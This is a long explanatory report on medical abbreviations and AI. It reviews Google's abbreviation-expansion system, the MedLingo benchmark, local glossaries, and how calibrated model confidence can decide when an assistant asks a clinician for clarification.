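Staff who doubt an order do not always query it. The MEDMARX analysts noted that hospitals often leave pharmacists and nurses to contact prescribers about confusing abbreviations. They said this often causes conflict between the professions and worsens communication. They wanted senior doctors to enforce the ban and hold habitual offenders to account, which would relieve pharmacists and nurses of policing the doctors they have to phone.

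Fear of the prescriber stops some staff from querying unclear orders. In 2003 ISMP surveyed more than 2,000 nurses, pharmacists and other staff about intimidation. About 40% of those who had had concerns about an order said that, at least once in the past year, they had assumed it was correct rather than deal with an intimidating prescriber. About half of all respondents said intimidation had changed how they handled questions about orders. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, and the survey is old, but ISMP found in later surveys that disrespectful behaviour was still common.

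These answers partly fill a gap in the error reports, which don't show whether the reader had any doubt. At least some readers had doubts but kept quiet, so better detection of ambiguity would not have helped them.

Rules that require too many questions can also discourage staff from asking. Under NursingCenter's card, a nurse who finds an abbreviation in a medication order should request clarification and have the order rewritten. Taken literally, this would require a call about every "mg", which no ward could manage. ISMP's rule is more practical. It requires a reader who is uncertain to check with the writer, though it doesn't help when a reader misunderstands an abbreviation but feels sure of its meaning.

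### What an assistant could borrow

The easiest hospital practice for AI assistants to copy is writing terms out in full. Hospitals struggled to change the habits of thousands of doctors, but a developer can make an assistant write "units" and "daily" every time and check its output with simple software. The main obstacle is order systems with short or fixed fields.

Writing out an abbreviation is safe only once its meaning is clear. An assistant that expands an uncertain "MS" to "morphine sulfate" may order the wrong drug, even though it has followed the Joint Commission's old rule.

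A developer could also give the assistant a short list of terms that it must never guess in an order, such as "MS", "IT" and "AZT". The assistant would ask about these however confident it was, which is the main advantage over a rule based on confidence, since many of the worst errors in the reports came from people who felt sure. The question will usually be unnecessary for "MS 4 mg IV", but the doctor can answer it in a few seconds, and the Pennsylvania magnesium case shows that the unit does not reliably show which drug was meant.

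Such a list has to stay short and apply mainly to orders. "SSRI" in a psychiatrist's note almost always means an antidepressant, so the assistant need not ask. ISMP's 80 entries are too many for automatic questions, and a better list would include only the few that are ambiguous in typed text and involve dangerous drugs or routes. It would still miss any abbreviation that nobody has reported yet, so the assistant would need some way to judge abbreviations that aren't listed.

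When an order is unclear, pharmacists usually know whom to call, because the prescriber's name is on it, and they can hold back the drug until they get an answer. An assistant built into an ordering system could do the same if the hospital allows it to block orders, but one that summarises old notes usually can't do either.

People who use an AI assistant may be afraid to question a bad-tempered doctor. If the assistant tells a nurse that "MS" is unclear, the nurse still has to phone the prescriber. The assistant can make the call easier by finding the prescriber's name and drafting a precise question, but it would be better for the assistant to ask the doctor directly, before the order reaches the nurse.

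## Google's system that expands every abbreviation

An assistant that could work out shorthand from the surrounding words would seldom need to interrupt a doctor to ask what it meant. The strongest case that a machine can do this came from a system that Rajkomar and colleagues at Google published in December 2022. It takes a snippet of a clinical note and writes out every abbreviation in full, without asking the user anything. In one demonstration, a sentence about a patient called Ms W contained "ms" five times. The system left the title alone and correctly expanded the other four to multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate, musculoskeletal and mental status.

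### Systems before 2022

Older systems usually expanded abbreviations in two stages. One program found the abbreviations, often by matching words against a list, and then a separate model for each abbreviation chose among its known meanings. List matching works badly for words like "it", which can also stand for "iliotibial" (describing a band of tissue along the thigh). The Google team counted 180 medical abbreviations that are also English words. One earlier detector found 71% of the abbreviations in notes from the source it had trained on, but only 27% in notes from elsewhere.

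The other difficulty was a lack of training data. A model learns to expand shorthand most easily from pairs of texts, one abbreviated and one written out, but nobody had a large collection of clinical notes in both forms. Researchers who built such pairs from real notes also risked leaking patients' details.

### Learning from web pages

Rajkomar and colleagues avoided patient records by working backwards from public web pages about health. Such pages spell out many medical terms, so a program can swap the full phrases for abbreviations and keep the original sentence as the right answer. "Patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". (Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat.) The procedure had five steps:

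1. The team merged several lists of medical abbreviations, added some of its own and corrected the worst entries. The resulting dictionary had 3,758 abbreviations and 5,794 pairs of an abbreviation and a sense.
2. A program cut the web pages into snippets of one to three sentences and looked for phrases in the dictionary.
3. It thinned out the snippets that contained only common phrases.
4. In the snippets it kept, it replaced each phrase with an abbreviation 95% of the time. If a phrase had several abbreviations, as atrial fibrillation has "af" and "afib", it picked one at random.
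5. It mixed in a few snippets with no replacements, so that the model would also learn when to leave text alone.

The program had to thin the snippets because "patient" appears on the web thousands of times more often than a rare disease. For each phrase, it calculated a chance of keeping the snippet, 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times it had already replaced that phrase in the same batch of pages. This chance is 100% for a phrase it has not yet replaced, 10% after nine replacements and 0.1% after 999. A snippet with several phrases got the highest of their chances, so one that mentioned a rare disease could be kept even if it also contained "patient". The program then grouped the snippets by their rarest replaced phrase and kept at most 1,000 from each group, which left about five million examples.

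The team used these examples to train T5, a type of model that takes in text and writes new text. The largest version had 80 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Because the model rewrites the whole snippet, it both detects abbreviations and expands them, and it copies unchanged any word it treats as ordinary English. It can also use one abbreviation to interpret another. In "chronic lbp who failed pt", knowing that "lbp" means low back pain helps the model interpret "pt" as physical therapy rather than "patient".

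At first the models left too many abbreviations unexpanded, and larger models did so more often. The team thought the web pages used for training were part of the cause. Half the training snippets contained abbreviations that the pages' own writers had used. These were also unexpanded in the target output, so the model learned to leave such terms as they were.

To get the model to expand more abbreviations, the system feeds its output back in as new input until nothing changes. It then checks the model's next most likely output. If that output changes the text and scores above a fixed threshold, the system adopts it and continues from there. This raised accuracy a good deal, but it also means that readers see some expansions even though the model's most likely output left the abbreviation unchanged.

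### Results on four sets of notes

Clinicians wrote 302 of the test snippets for the study. The rest came from real notes at the University of Minnesota, the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston (the MIMIC-III collection) and two other Boston hospitals (i2b2-2014).

| Test set | Snippets | Abbreviations it tried to expand | Expansions that were right | Right overall | Right overall, ambiguous terms only |
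|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | 302 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Minnesota | 21,514 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| MIMIC-III | 6,544 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| i2b2-2014 | 2,888 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 95.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 92.1% to 97.1%. Some of the failures are harmless. In the Minnesota notes, 541 of the test abbreviations were part of a brand name, such as "Tylenol PM", and the system lost marks for sensibly leaving them alone. In the snippets written for the study, it expanded all 38 English words that served as abbreviations and changed only 4 of the 512 that were ordinary English, for example by writing "by" for "per".

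Most of the system's errors were on ambiguous abbreviations. It was right more than 99% of the time when the dictionary listed only one sense for an abbreviation, but when there were several, about one expansion in 20 was wrong in the hospital notes. This is a good argument for inferring the sense, because an assistant that asked about every ambiguous abbreviation would ask roughly 20 questions for each wrong expansion it prevented, which few doctors would tolerate.

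The tests were easier than work on a real ward in one respect, because they hardly ever required a sense outside the system's dictionary. The team made the Boston test sets the same way as the training data, using its own program to insert the abbreviations. From the Minnesota data, it kept only 123 of the 410 abbreviation-sense pairs, because the rest were missing from its dictionary and looked unreliable. Every expansion the system gave in these tests came from the dictionary. If a hospital uses an abbreviation in a sense of its own that the dictionary lacks, the system will probably leave it unexpanded or expand it wrongly. Models did poorly on MedLingo, a later test of shorthand that is rare on the web.

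The team also checked some abbreviations that the Boston doctors had typed themselves. A physician judged 147 of 154 expansions correct in one collection and 150 of 154 in the other, about the same as in the main tests. But the physician saw only the snippet, so if the text supported two meanings, the check could show that the system's choice was reasonable, but not that it was what the writer had meant.

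### The comparison with doctors

The system scored 97.6% on a task where three board-certified physicians (fully qualified specialists in internal medicine) averaged 88.7%. The physicians wrote out the abbreviations in 30 of the snippets that clinicians had composed for the study, each containing at least three abbreviations. They could not look anything up, because the team wanted to imitate a busy clinic. Three medical students working under the same rules also averaged 88.7%. Three laypeople, all engineers who worked in health, scored 28.6%, and three others who could search Google for up to two minutes per snippet scored 74.5%.

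Everyone was told not to expand an abbreviation unless they were reasonably confident of it, yet the headline score counts each one they left alone as a failure. The score can be taken apart:

| Out of every 100 abbreviations | Physicians | System |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Left unexpanded | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Expanded wrongly | 3.7 | 0.8 |

About two-thirds of the physicians' shortfall is therefore shorthand they did not expand. Some of it was trivial, such as "cm" for centimetre, which they use every day and saw no need to spell out. In other cases they may have been unsure and followed the instruction to abstain. The system still made fewer outright mistakes, but its lead falls from 9 points to about 3 when only wrong expansions are counted. With three physicians and 30 snippets, either number could easily shift in a larger study.

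The physicians also lacked the rest of the record and colleagues to ask, which a doctor normally has. The experiment compared two ways of guessing from a snippet, so it could not show how either compares with asking the writer.

### Later models

General-purpose chatbots soon matched the specialised system on the English test data. Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler, in *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives* (2025), report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had earlier reached 98% on part of the Minnesota data without task-specific training. That data has been public since 2012, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training, which could have raised its score.

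GPT-4 scored 65% on 500 snippets from an Austrian hospital network. Kugic and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o, to write practice examples for a smaller German medical model, which scored 69%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The gap between 98% and 65% is probably not all due to German. The Austrian test used just three acronyms, "AP", "HT" and "VA", chosen because each has several senses, and gave about 100 characters of context. GPT-4 was also instructed to reply with only the short form and the long form, so it couldn't express doubt without disobeying the instructions.

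Specialised models also kept improving. In *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification* (2024), Sung, Hu and Chen got 98.2% on the Minnesota data with a much smaller model that scores each possible sense against the sentence and picks the highest. This task is easier than Google's because somebody has already marked the abbreviation and listed its possible senses.

*Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4 with Meta's LLaMA models on MeDAL, a large set of ambiguous abbreviations in medical journal abstracts. GPT-4 did substantially better. But journal abstracts are written in full, edited sentences, which give a model more context than a note like "PMH: MS, HTN" does.

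Some hospitals won't send patients' notes to an outside company, so in 2026 Aithal and colleagues tested small models that run on local devices. General-purpose models expanded about 65.5% of abbreviations correctly, and medical models about 81%. A hospital that keeps its notes in-house may therefore have to accept a much higher error rate than the best published one.

The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4, and Kugic and colleagues expected future models to beat its German score. The English benchmark can measure little further progress, since a model already scores 98% on it. A review led by Kugic (2024) found too few studies of single-character abbreviations and of languages other than English. One single-character abbreviation, "U" for units, was behind more than half of the harmful MEDMARX reports.

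### What readers gain

Patients understand far more when abbreviations are written out. *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 60 heart failure patients at three American hospitals. The half who read clinical text with ten common abbreviations understood 62% of the terms, while the half who read the same terms in full understood 95%.

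| Term | Understood when abbreviated | Understood in full |
|---|---|---|
| HF (heart failure) | 20% | 100% |
| HTN (hypertension) | 23% | 97% |
| hx (history) | 43% | 100% |
| pt (patient) | 67% | 100% |
| BP (blood pressure) | 83% | 100% |
| MI (myocardial infarction) | 37% | 53% |

Only one in five patients recognised "HF", although everyone in the trial had heart failure. Expanding "MI" barely helped, because many people don't know what a myocardial infarction is either. They need plain language, such as "heart attack". *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* tested that broader change. Readers answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly when ChatGPT had simplified the reports, compared with 62% for the originals, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from changes to abbreviations.

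A system that is right 95% of the time would also be a great help to hospital staff. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites a 2011 Australian study in which staff from several professions correctly interpreted only 43% of common abbreviations in surgical admission notes.

None of these ten terms was likely to confuse the people who prepared the trial, and every expansion was correct. The trial therefore measured the benefit of correct expansions but not the harm of wrong ones. A patient who reads a wrong expansion will understand the words and have less reason to doubt them than an unexplained abbreviation.

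### The arithmetic of a whole note

A system's accuracy per abbreviation can be much higher than its accuracy per note. Suppose a note contains 50 abbreviations and a system expands each correctly 97% of the time. On average, it will make 1.5 errors in such a note (50 × 0.03). If the errors are independent, the chance that the note has none is about 22% (0.97^50).

| Accuracy per abbreviation | Wrong expansions expected in 50 | Chance of none |
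|---|---|---|
| 92.1% | 4.0 | 2% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 98% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Fifty abbreviations is a lot for one note, but not unrealistic. Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, counted 33,824 abbreviations in 1,102 hospital discharge summaries, or about 31 each. At 97% accuracy, 39% of notes with 31 abbreviations would have no errors.

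These numbers probably understate how well the Google system works. Its 97.0% figure counts unexpanded abbreviations as failures, and those made up nearly a third of the failures in the snippets written for the study. The Boston tests also deliberately limited how often any one common term appeared, whereas real notes are full of easy ones like "BP".

A fairer estimate would include only the ambiguous terms. Of the Malaysian abbreviations, 22.6% were ambiguous, or about seven per note. If one in 20 of those is expanded wrongly, roughly 30% of notes will contain at least one error. This estimate is rough because it applies American error rates to Malaysian notes and assumes that errors are independent. In practice errors will cluster, because a system that misreads "MS" once in a note may well misread it again. The average number of errors per note would stay the same, but they would be concentrated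 in fewer notes.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Someone who knows that a note probably contains one wrong expansion still has to find it, and an average accuracy doesn't help them do that. In the Malaysian notes, "mg" meant milligram 1,069 times and magnesium 9 times, so a program that always wrote "milligram" would be 99.2% accurate but wrong every time "mg" meant magnesium. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues found "PR" much harder. It usually meant pulse rate but sometimes meant "per rectal" or a leaking heart valve, and none of their methods separated the three well.

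Some errors also matter more than others. In a table by Harshe and colleagues, "HLD" can mean hyperlipidaemia (too much fat in the blood) or haloperidol decanoate, a long-acting antipsychotic injection. A summary that confuses the two either lists a psychiatric drug the patient never had or omits one they are taking. In an accuracy score, that mistake counts the same as a wrong expansion of "FOB", which can mean foot of bed or father of baby.

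Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical effect of the system's errors is unknown. They also do not settle whether it would be better to leave rare abbreviations unexpanded than to expand them with some errors. A full translation with an occasional mistake may be worth having for a patient reading an old letter at home, but it is much harder to justify in a drug order.

The system's output makes this harder for the reader to judge, because it is ordinary prose in which a high-confidence expansion looks the same as one the model made only when pushed. Other software may then use that text as input. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*, a 2026 study that reuses Google's dictionary, expands abbreviations first, then translates German notes into English, links the terms to standard medical codes and classifies patients as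 having heart failure or not. A wrong expansion at the start could pass through all three later steps without anyone seeing the original abbreviation.

Keeping the abbreviation next to its expansion, as in "multiple sclerosis (MS)", would be easy and would let readers see that a machine had interpreted it. It wouldn't show which interpretations were doubtful. A model like the one Sung and colleagues built already scores every candidate meaning, so software could also display the second-highest-scoring one when the top two scores are close, if close scores reliably predict errors.

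Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues propose expanding abbreviations while the clinician is still writing. The software would highlight an ambiguous abbreviation and offer its possible meanings, and the clinician would confirm the right one.

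## MedLingo, a test of shorthand that is rare on the web

Software can offer a clinician the right meaning of an abbreviation only if it has learned that meaning. High scores on the Minnesota notes don't show that it has, because many of those notes make the answer easy to find. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) introduced MedLingo, a test that removes most of this help. They found that models tend to fail on shorthand that rarely appears on the web, even if doctors write it every day.

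### How the older test flatters models

The Minnesota notes are a dataset called the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), and some of its snippets spell out the abbreviation being tested. Jia and colleagues cite one that mentions an "Enterocutaneous fistula" (an abnormal passage between the gut and the skin) and later an "EC fistula". A model can match the two without having seen "EC" used this way before.

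A model can also score well while ignoring the context. In a cleaned version of CASI, "PT" means physical therapy 452 times, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) 22 times, posterior tibial 21 times and prothrombin once. A program that always answered "physical therapy" would be right 91% of the time. Adams, Ketenci and colleagues (2020) found in *Zero-Shot Clinical Acronym Expansion via Latent Meaning Cells* that always picking the most common sense scored 78% on CASI, but only 42% and 47% on two sets they built from other hospitals' notes. Their own model did worse than this rule on CASI, scoring 71%, but easily beat it on the other two sets.

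According to Adams and colleagues, CASI leaves out the examples that people could not resolve from the nearby words. This gap is more serious for anyone deciding when an assistant should ask, because a question would be most useful in those cases and a high CASI score does not measure how a model handles them.

### How MedLingo works

Jia and colleagues started with 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. They used a program to pick out strings that looked like abbreviations and discard common English words. They then chose 100 terms, some frequent in the notes and some rare, and worked out what each meant in the notes. They drafted one short question per term with help from OpenAI's o1 model, then revised the questions by hand so that they gave few clues to the answer.

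Before each question, the model saw a worked example: "In a clinical note that mentions a high creat, creat stands for creatine." The example is probably wrong, because a high "creat" in a real note almost always means creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Some official answers are debatable too. The answer key defines "Tc" as tympanic membrane temperature, but hospital notes often use it for the patient's current temperature.

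Three AI models judged whether each answer matched the key, and the researchers settled the 4.6% of cases where the judges disagreed. One judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested.

### The scores

The table compares MedLingo with a version of CASI that Jia and colleagues limited to 50 examples per sense. "7B" means that a model has seven billion parameters.

| Model | Balanced CASI | MedLingo |
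|---|---|---|
| Flan T5 11B | 37% | 38% |
| Alpaca 7B | 52% | 50% |
| OLMo Instruct 7B | 53% | 54% |
| LLaMA 7B | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA 65B | 64% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 96% |

Apart from Flan T5, the older open models scored between 50% and 71%. MedLingo's advantage is that a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model doesn't know the term. It is not simply a harder test, since most models did at least as well on it as on the balanced CASI. MedLingo has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

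All these models are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best, dates from October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Nobody appears to have published MedLingo scores for the leading models of 2026. Their scores could hardly differ much anyway, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only four questions wrong. The smaller models' scores still matter to hospitals that run a model in-house.

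### Why models know some terms and not others

Language models learn most of their vocabulary from large collections of web pages and other public text. Jia and colleagues estimated how many documents in three such collections use an abbreviation with its intended meaning. They first counted the documents that contain both terms, such as "CA" and "cancer". Because "CA" may stand for California in some of these, they had GPT-4o check a sample of up to 500 documents per term. If 10,000 documents contained both terms and 60% of the sample used "CA" to mean cancer, the estimate would be 6,000.

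They then compared these estimates with the models' accuracy on CASI, using rank correlation. This measure is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, so models generally did better on terms explained more often on the web.

This is consistent with models learning shorthand by seeing it next to its meaning, but doesn't prove it. The correlation was no stronger for the collection a model had trained on than for the others, probably because the collections contain similar text. Model size also matters. Among LLaMA models trained on the same data, the smallest never recognised "AMA" as advanced maternal age, while the largest did so 94% of the time.

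Shorthand that is common in hospital notes is not necessarily explained often on the web. For the MedLingo terms, the rank correlation between use in the hospital's notes and frequency in Dolma, one of the public collections, was only 0.15. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 13% of the time (p = 0.13).

For example, "AVSS" stands for "afebrile, vital signs stable", meaning that the patient has no fever and measurements such as pulse and blood pressure are steady. It appears 10,766 times in the hospital's discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma connect it with its meaning. They found none in the other two collections. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

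| Shorthand | Uses in hospital notes | Matching documents in Dolma | Models trained on the public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM (moist mucous membranes) | 168,801 | 1 | All wrong |
| AVSS | 10,766 | 12 | All wrong |
| RUQUS (right upper quadrant ultrasound) | 6,149 | 18 | All right |
| HTN (hypertension) | 285,064 | 100,600 | All right |
| GBM (glioblastoma, a brain tumour) | 1,824 | 204,479 | All right |

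"RUQUS" is an exception, perhaps because the models could piece it together from "RUQ" and "US", which are common separately. "AVSS" is harder to piece together this way.

### Medical training and hospital notes

Extra medical training doesn't reliably fill these gaps. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 with additional medical training, scored 80% on MedLingo, while the original scored 83%. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) had models choose the definition of a medical term from five options. A general Llama model got 76.1% right and a medical version got 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

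Training on hospital notes seems to help much more. MeLLaMA 13B, which was trained on medical articles and clinical notes, scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it was built on. But its training data included MIMIC-IV, the collection that supplied the MedLingo terms, so the gain suggests that a model can learn one hospital's shorthand from that hospital's notes. The benefit might be smaller at other hospitals.

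### Looking a term up instead of asking

"AVSS" isn't ambiguous in an ordinary examination note, so a model that gets it wrong doesn't know the term and should look it up rather than ask a doctor. Other failures may involve ambiguity as well as ignorance. All the models trained on the public collections got "NC" wrong too. The answer key gives it as normocephalic (having a normally shaped head), but it can also mean nasal cannula, a tube that delivers oxygen through the nose.

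The user may not know the term either. In *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*, 46 doctors and nurses interpreted 20 abbreviations from patients' records. Only four of the abbreviations were interpreted as intended by more than half of the participants, and nobody realised that "AP" meant abdominal pain. An assistant that asked these participants what an abbreviation meant would often have got a wrong answer or none.

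Looking up shorthand can work even when a model did not learn it in training, because a lookup needs only one good page. Dolma had just one document matching "HKS", the heel-knee-shin test of coordination, and it came from a medical encyclopaedia or dictionary. No model trained on the public collections could expand the term, but a program that found that page could have. Web search also has limits. Jia and colleagues found no documents matching "RPRNR", a negative result on a syphilis test, in any of the three collections, although it appears 1,317 times in the hospital's notes.

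An assistant can also look up every abbreviation, including those it would otherwise have expanded wrongly with confidence.

Looking up unfamiliar shorthand in a large dictionary can leave several meanings to choose from. The database by Liu and colleagues covers 104,057 abbreviations, and 23% of them have more than one sense. *LELA* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose among an average of 200 candidate meanings per acronym. Three fairly small open models got 54% to 62% of the biomedical acronyms right. Always choosing the most common meaning would have got 54% right. Harshe and colleagues describe a similar risk, that clinicians who use search engines may accept the first plausible meaning they find.

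An assistant can narrow down what an abbreviation means by using what it knows about the note. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes software that first checks the type of entry and which department it came from, and searches the web only if these don't settle the meaning. If the department is cardiology, the software expands "PCI" to percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. It keeps the abbreviation in brackets after the expansion.

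Section headings help too, but clues learned from one hospital's records may not work at another. Adams and colleagues tested a rule that chose a meaning from the heading alone. It was 85% accurate on notes from the hospital whose records they used to build it, but only 46% to 48% accurate on notes from two others.

### Shorthand that belongs to one hospital

Larger models will probably keep learning rare public terms, but they can't learn a hospital's private shorthand if its notes aren't in their training data. Specialist shorthand causes similar problems. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that some of the remaining errors in coding German tumour diagnoses involved non-standard abbreviations that the models didn't recognise. MedLingo can't show how common such gaps are because all its terms came from one hospital.

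The simplest remedy is to give the assistant a local glossary. The closest evidence comes from a different task, removing details that could identify patients. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models on 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. With general instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 local identifiers, including the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH". When the researchers added four types of local identifier to the instructions, with examples, the model caught 48 of the 61.

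The model may have been able to interpret "TCH" without recognising it as text to remove, so this result doesn't show that a glossary would improve expansion by as much. Palacios and colleagues also wrote the extra instructions after studying errors in the same notes, which probably made the gain look larger. The longer instructions also led the model to remove more ordinary clinical text. A glossary could similarly lead an assistant to expand ordinary words that match its entries.

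Outside medicine, *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models a glossary of French railway terms and examples of how the acronyms were used. The system won a competition, but the paper didn't test it without the glossary, so the glossary's contribution is unknown. In 68 of the 492 training examples, none of the offered meanings was correct. An assistant with a glossary therefore needs to recognise when no entry fits.

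A hospital could build a useful glossary fairly quickly. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* counted 350 different abbreviations in 200 letters from one hospital. About half appeared only once, but those made up only about 10% of the 1,668 uses. A glossary of the recurring abbreviations would therefore cover most of the shorthand an assistant encounters, though new abbreviations would keep appearing.

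If a term is in neither the glossary nor a public dictionary, the assistant can ask the writer what it means and propose the answer as a new glossary entry. Someone at the hospital should check the entry before it is added, because a mistake would affect every later note that uses the term. Each entry should also record the department it came from.

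## Whether a model's stated confidence warns of a wrong expansion

A glossary lists a term's possible meanings, but an assistant must still decide when it is too unsure of its choice to use it. The simplest approach is to have the model state its confidence in each expansion and to ask the user when that confidence is low. But when Aithal and colleagues collected confidence figures from small models, some wrong expansions came with 98% confidence.

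### Small models and rare senses

The general-purpose models scored at best 0.988 out of 1 for finding abbreviations and about 0.655 for expanding them. The medical models scored 0.81 for expanding them, but on an easier test in which the researchers told the model which abbreviation to expand.

These expansion scores measure how many words match the official answer, not whether the meaning is right. "Magnesium sulfate" would get half marks for "morphine sulfate", while "physiotherapy" would get none for "physical therapy". The sentences also came from research abstracts, not clinical notes.

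Aithal and colleagues call a case *overshadowed* when the right sense is not the most common one in the data. In their example, "MS" appears in 100 sentences and means multiple sclerosis in 80, mitral stenosis in 15 and morphine sulfate in 5. The 20 sentences with the two rarer senses are overshadowed. A model that always gives the most common sense will get all 20 wrong, so a warning would help most in these cases.

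Only 6.2% of the 2,026 sentences in one test were overshadowed, and 9.7% of the 6,299 in the other. Aithal and colleagues don't report separate scores for the overshadowed sentences. The larger set has only about 1.2 expansions per abbreviation, so it mostly tests recall of terms rather than the ability to choose between two senses.

The researchers say that the models were often overconfident, but they did not publish a comparison of stated confidence with accuracy. The 98% figure therefore shows that confident errors happen, but not how common they are.

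In one published log, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, expressed doubt about how to expand "SP" in a sentence that said emergency department staff checked heart devices faster "as compared to SP". It wrote that it was "difficult to definitively determine the expansion of SP". An assistant should respond to such doubt by searching or asking. Here a search would probably have been enough, because abstracts usually spell out a term before they shorten it. But the software was built to return one expansion and one confidence figure, and the log doesn't include the figure for "SP". A doctor who saw only the expansion would not know that the model had expressed doubt.

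Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree may not help much either, because the model can repeat the same mistake. On general, non-medical text, the models tended to get a sentence right on all five runs or wrong on all five.

### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, often into ten equal bands, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

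ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model expands 100 abbreviations and gets 75 right:

| Stated confidence | Expansions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
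| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 55% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.115. In this example, the stated confidence is always too high, by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

### What an asking threshold needs

A separate measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

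The invented model has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,152 pairs and the same confidence in 561. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,152 + 280.5) / 1,875, or 0.76.

If the assistant asks whenever its confidence is below 90%, it will ask 40 questions. It will catch 19 of the 25 errors, and the other 21 questions will be unnecessary. With a threshold of 60%, it will ask only 10 questions but catch only 7 errors.

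Suppose a developer corrects the figures so that the model reports 90% instead of 95%, 60% instead of 80%, and 30% instead of 55%. The ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.76 because the order hasn't changed. The developer can still choose only between the same 40 questions and the same 10.

An asking threshold therefore depends mainly on good ranking. If the ranking is good but the confidence figures are too high, a developer can test the model on notes with known answers and adjust the threshold. Calibration matters when someone treats the figure as a probability, for example to weigh the risk of an error against the burden of asking.

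*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for diagnoses. A simple program that ranks diagnoses by their similarity to a case may put the right one near the top, but its scores are unreliable as probabilities. A different method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.02.

For a developer, the most practical measure may be the share of errors whose stated confidence falls below a given threshold. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, plots this "error catch rate". For the invented model, the rate is 76% at a threshold of 90%. The number of unnecessary questions should always appear beside this rate, because an assistant that asks about everything catches every error.

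### Exam questions with warnings added

Three medical studies from 2026 give fuller results than the abbreviation test, but they use multiple-choice questions, so their numbers may not carry over to abbreviations. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model had to choose an answer and state its confidence. These are the results for the unaltered questions:

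| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Share of errors with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the published error rates. Small differences in ECE mean little here, because two of the published values are slightly lower than the formula allows.

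Mistral was almost certain of every expansion but wrong half the time, so its confidence gave no useful warning of errors. GPT-5's confidence was far more useful. Asking whenever it was 80% or lower would have caught about four-fifths of the model's errors. This might also have led to many unnecessary questions, since GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%. The study doesn't report an AUROC, which would show how well GPT-5's confidence separated correct expansions from wrong ones.

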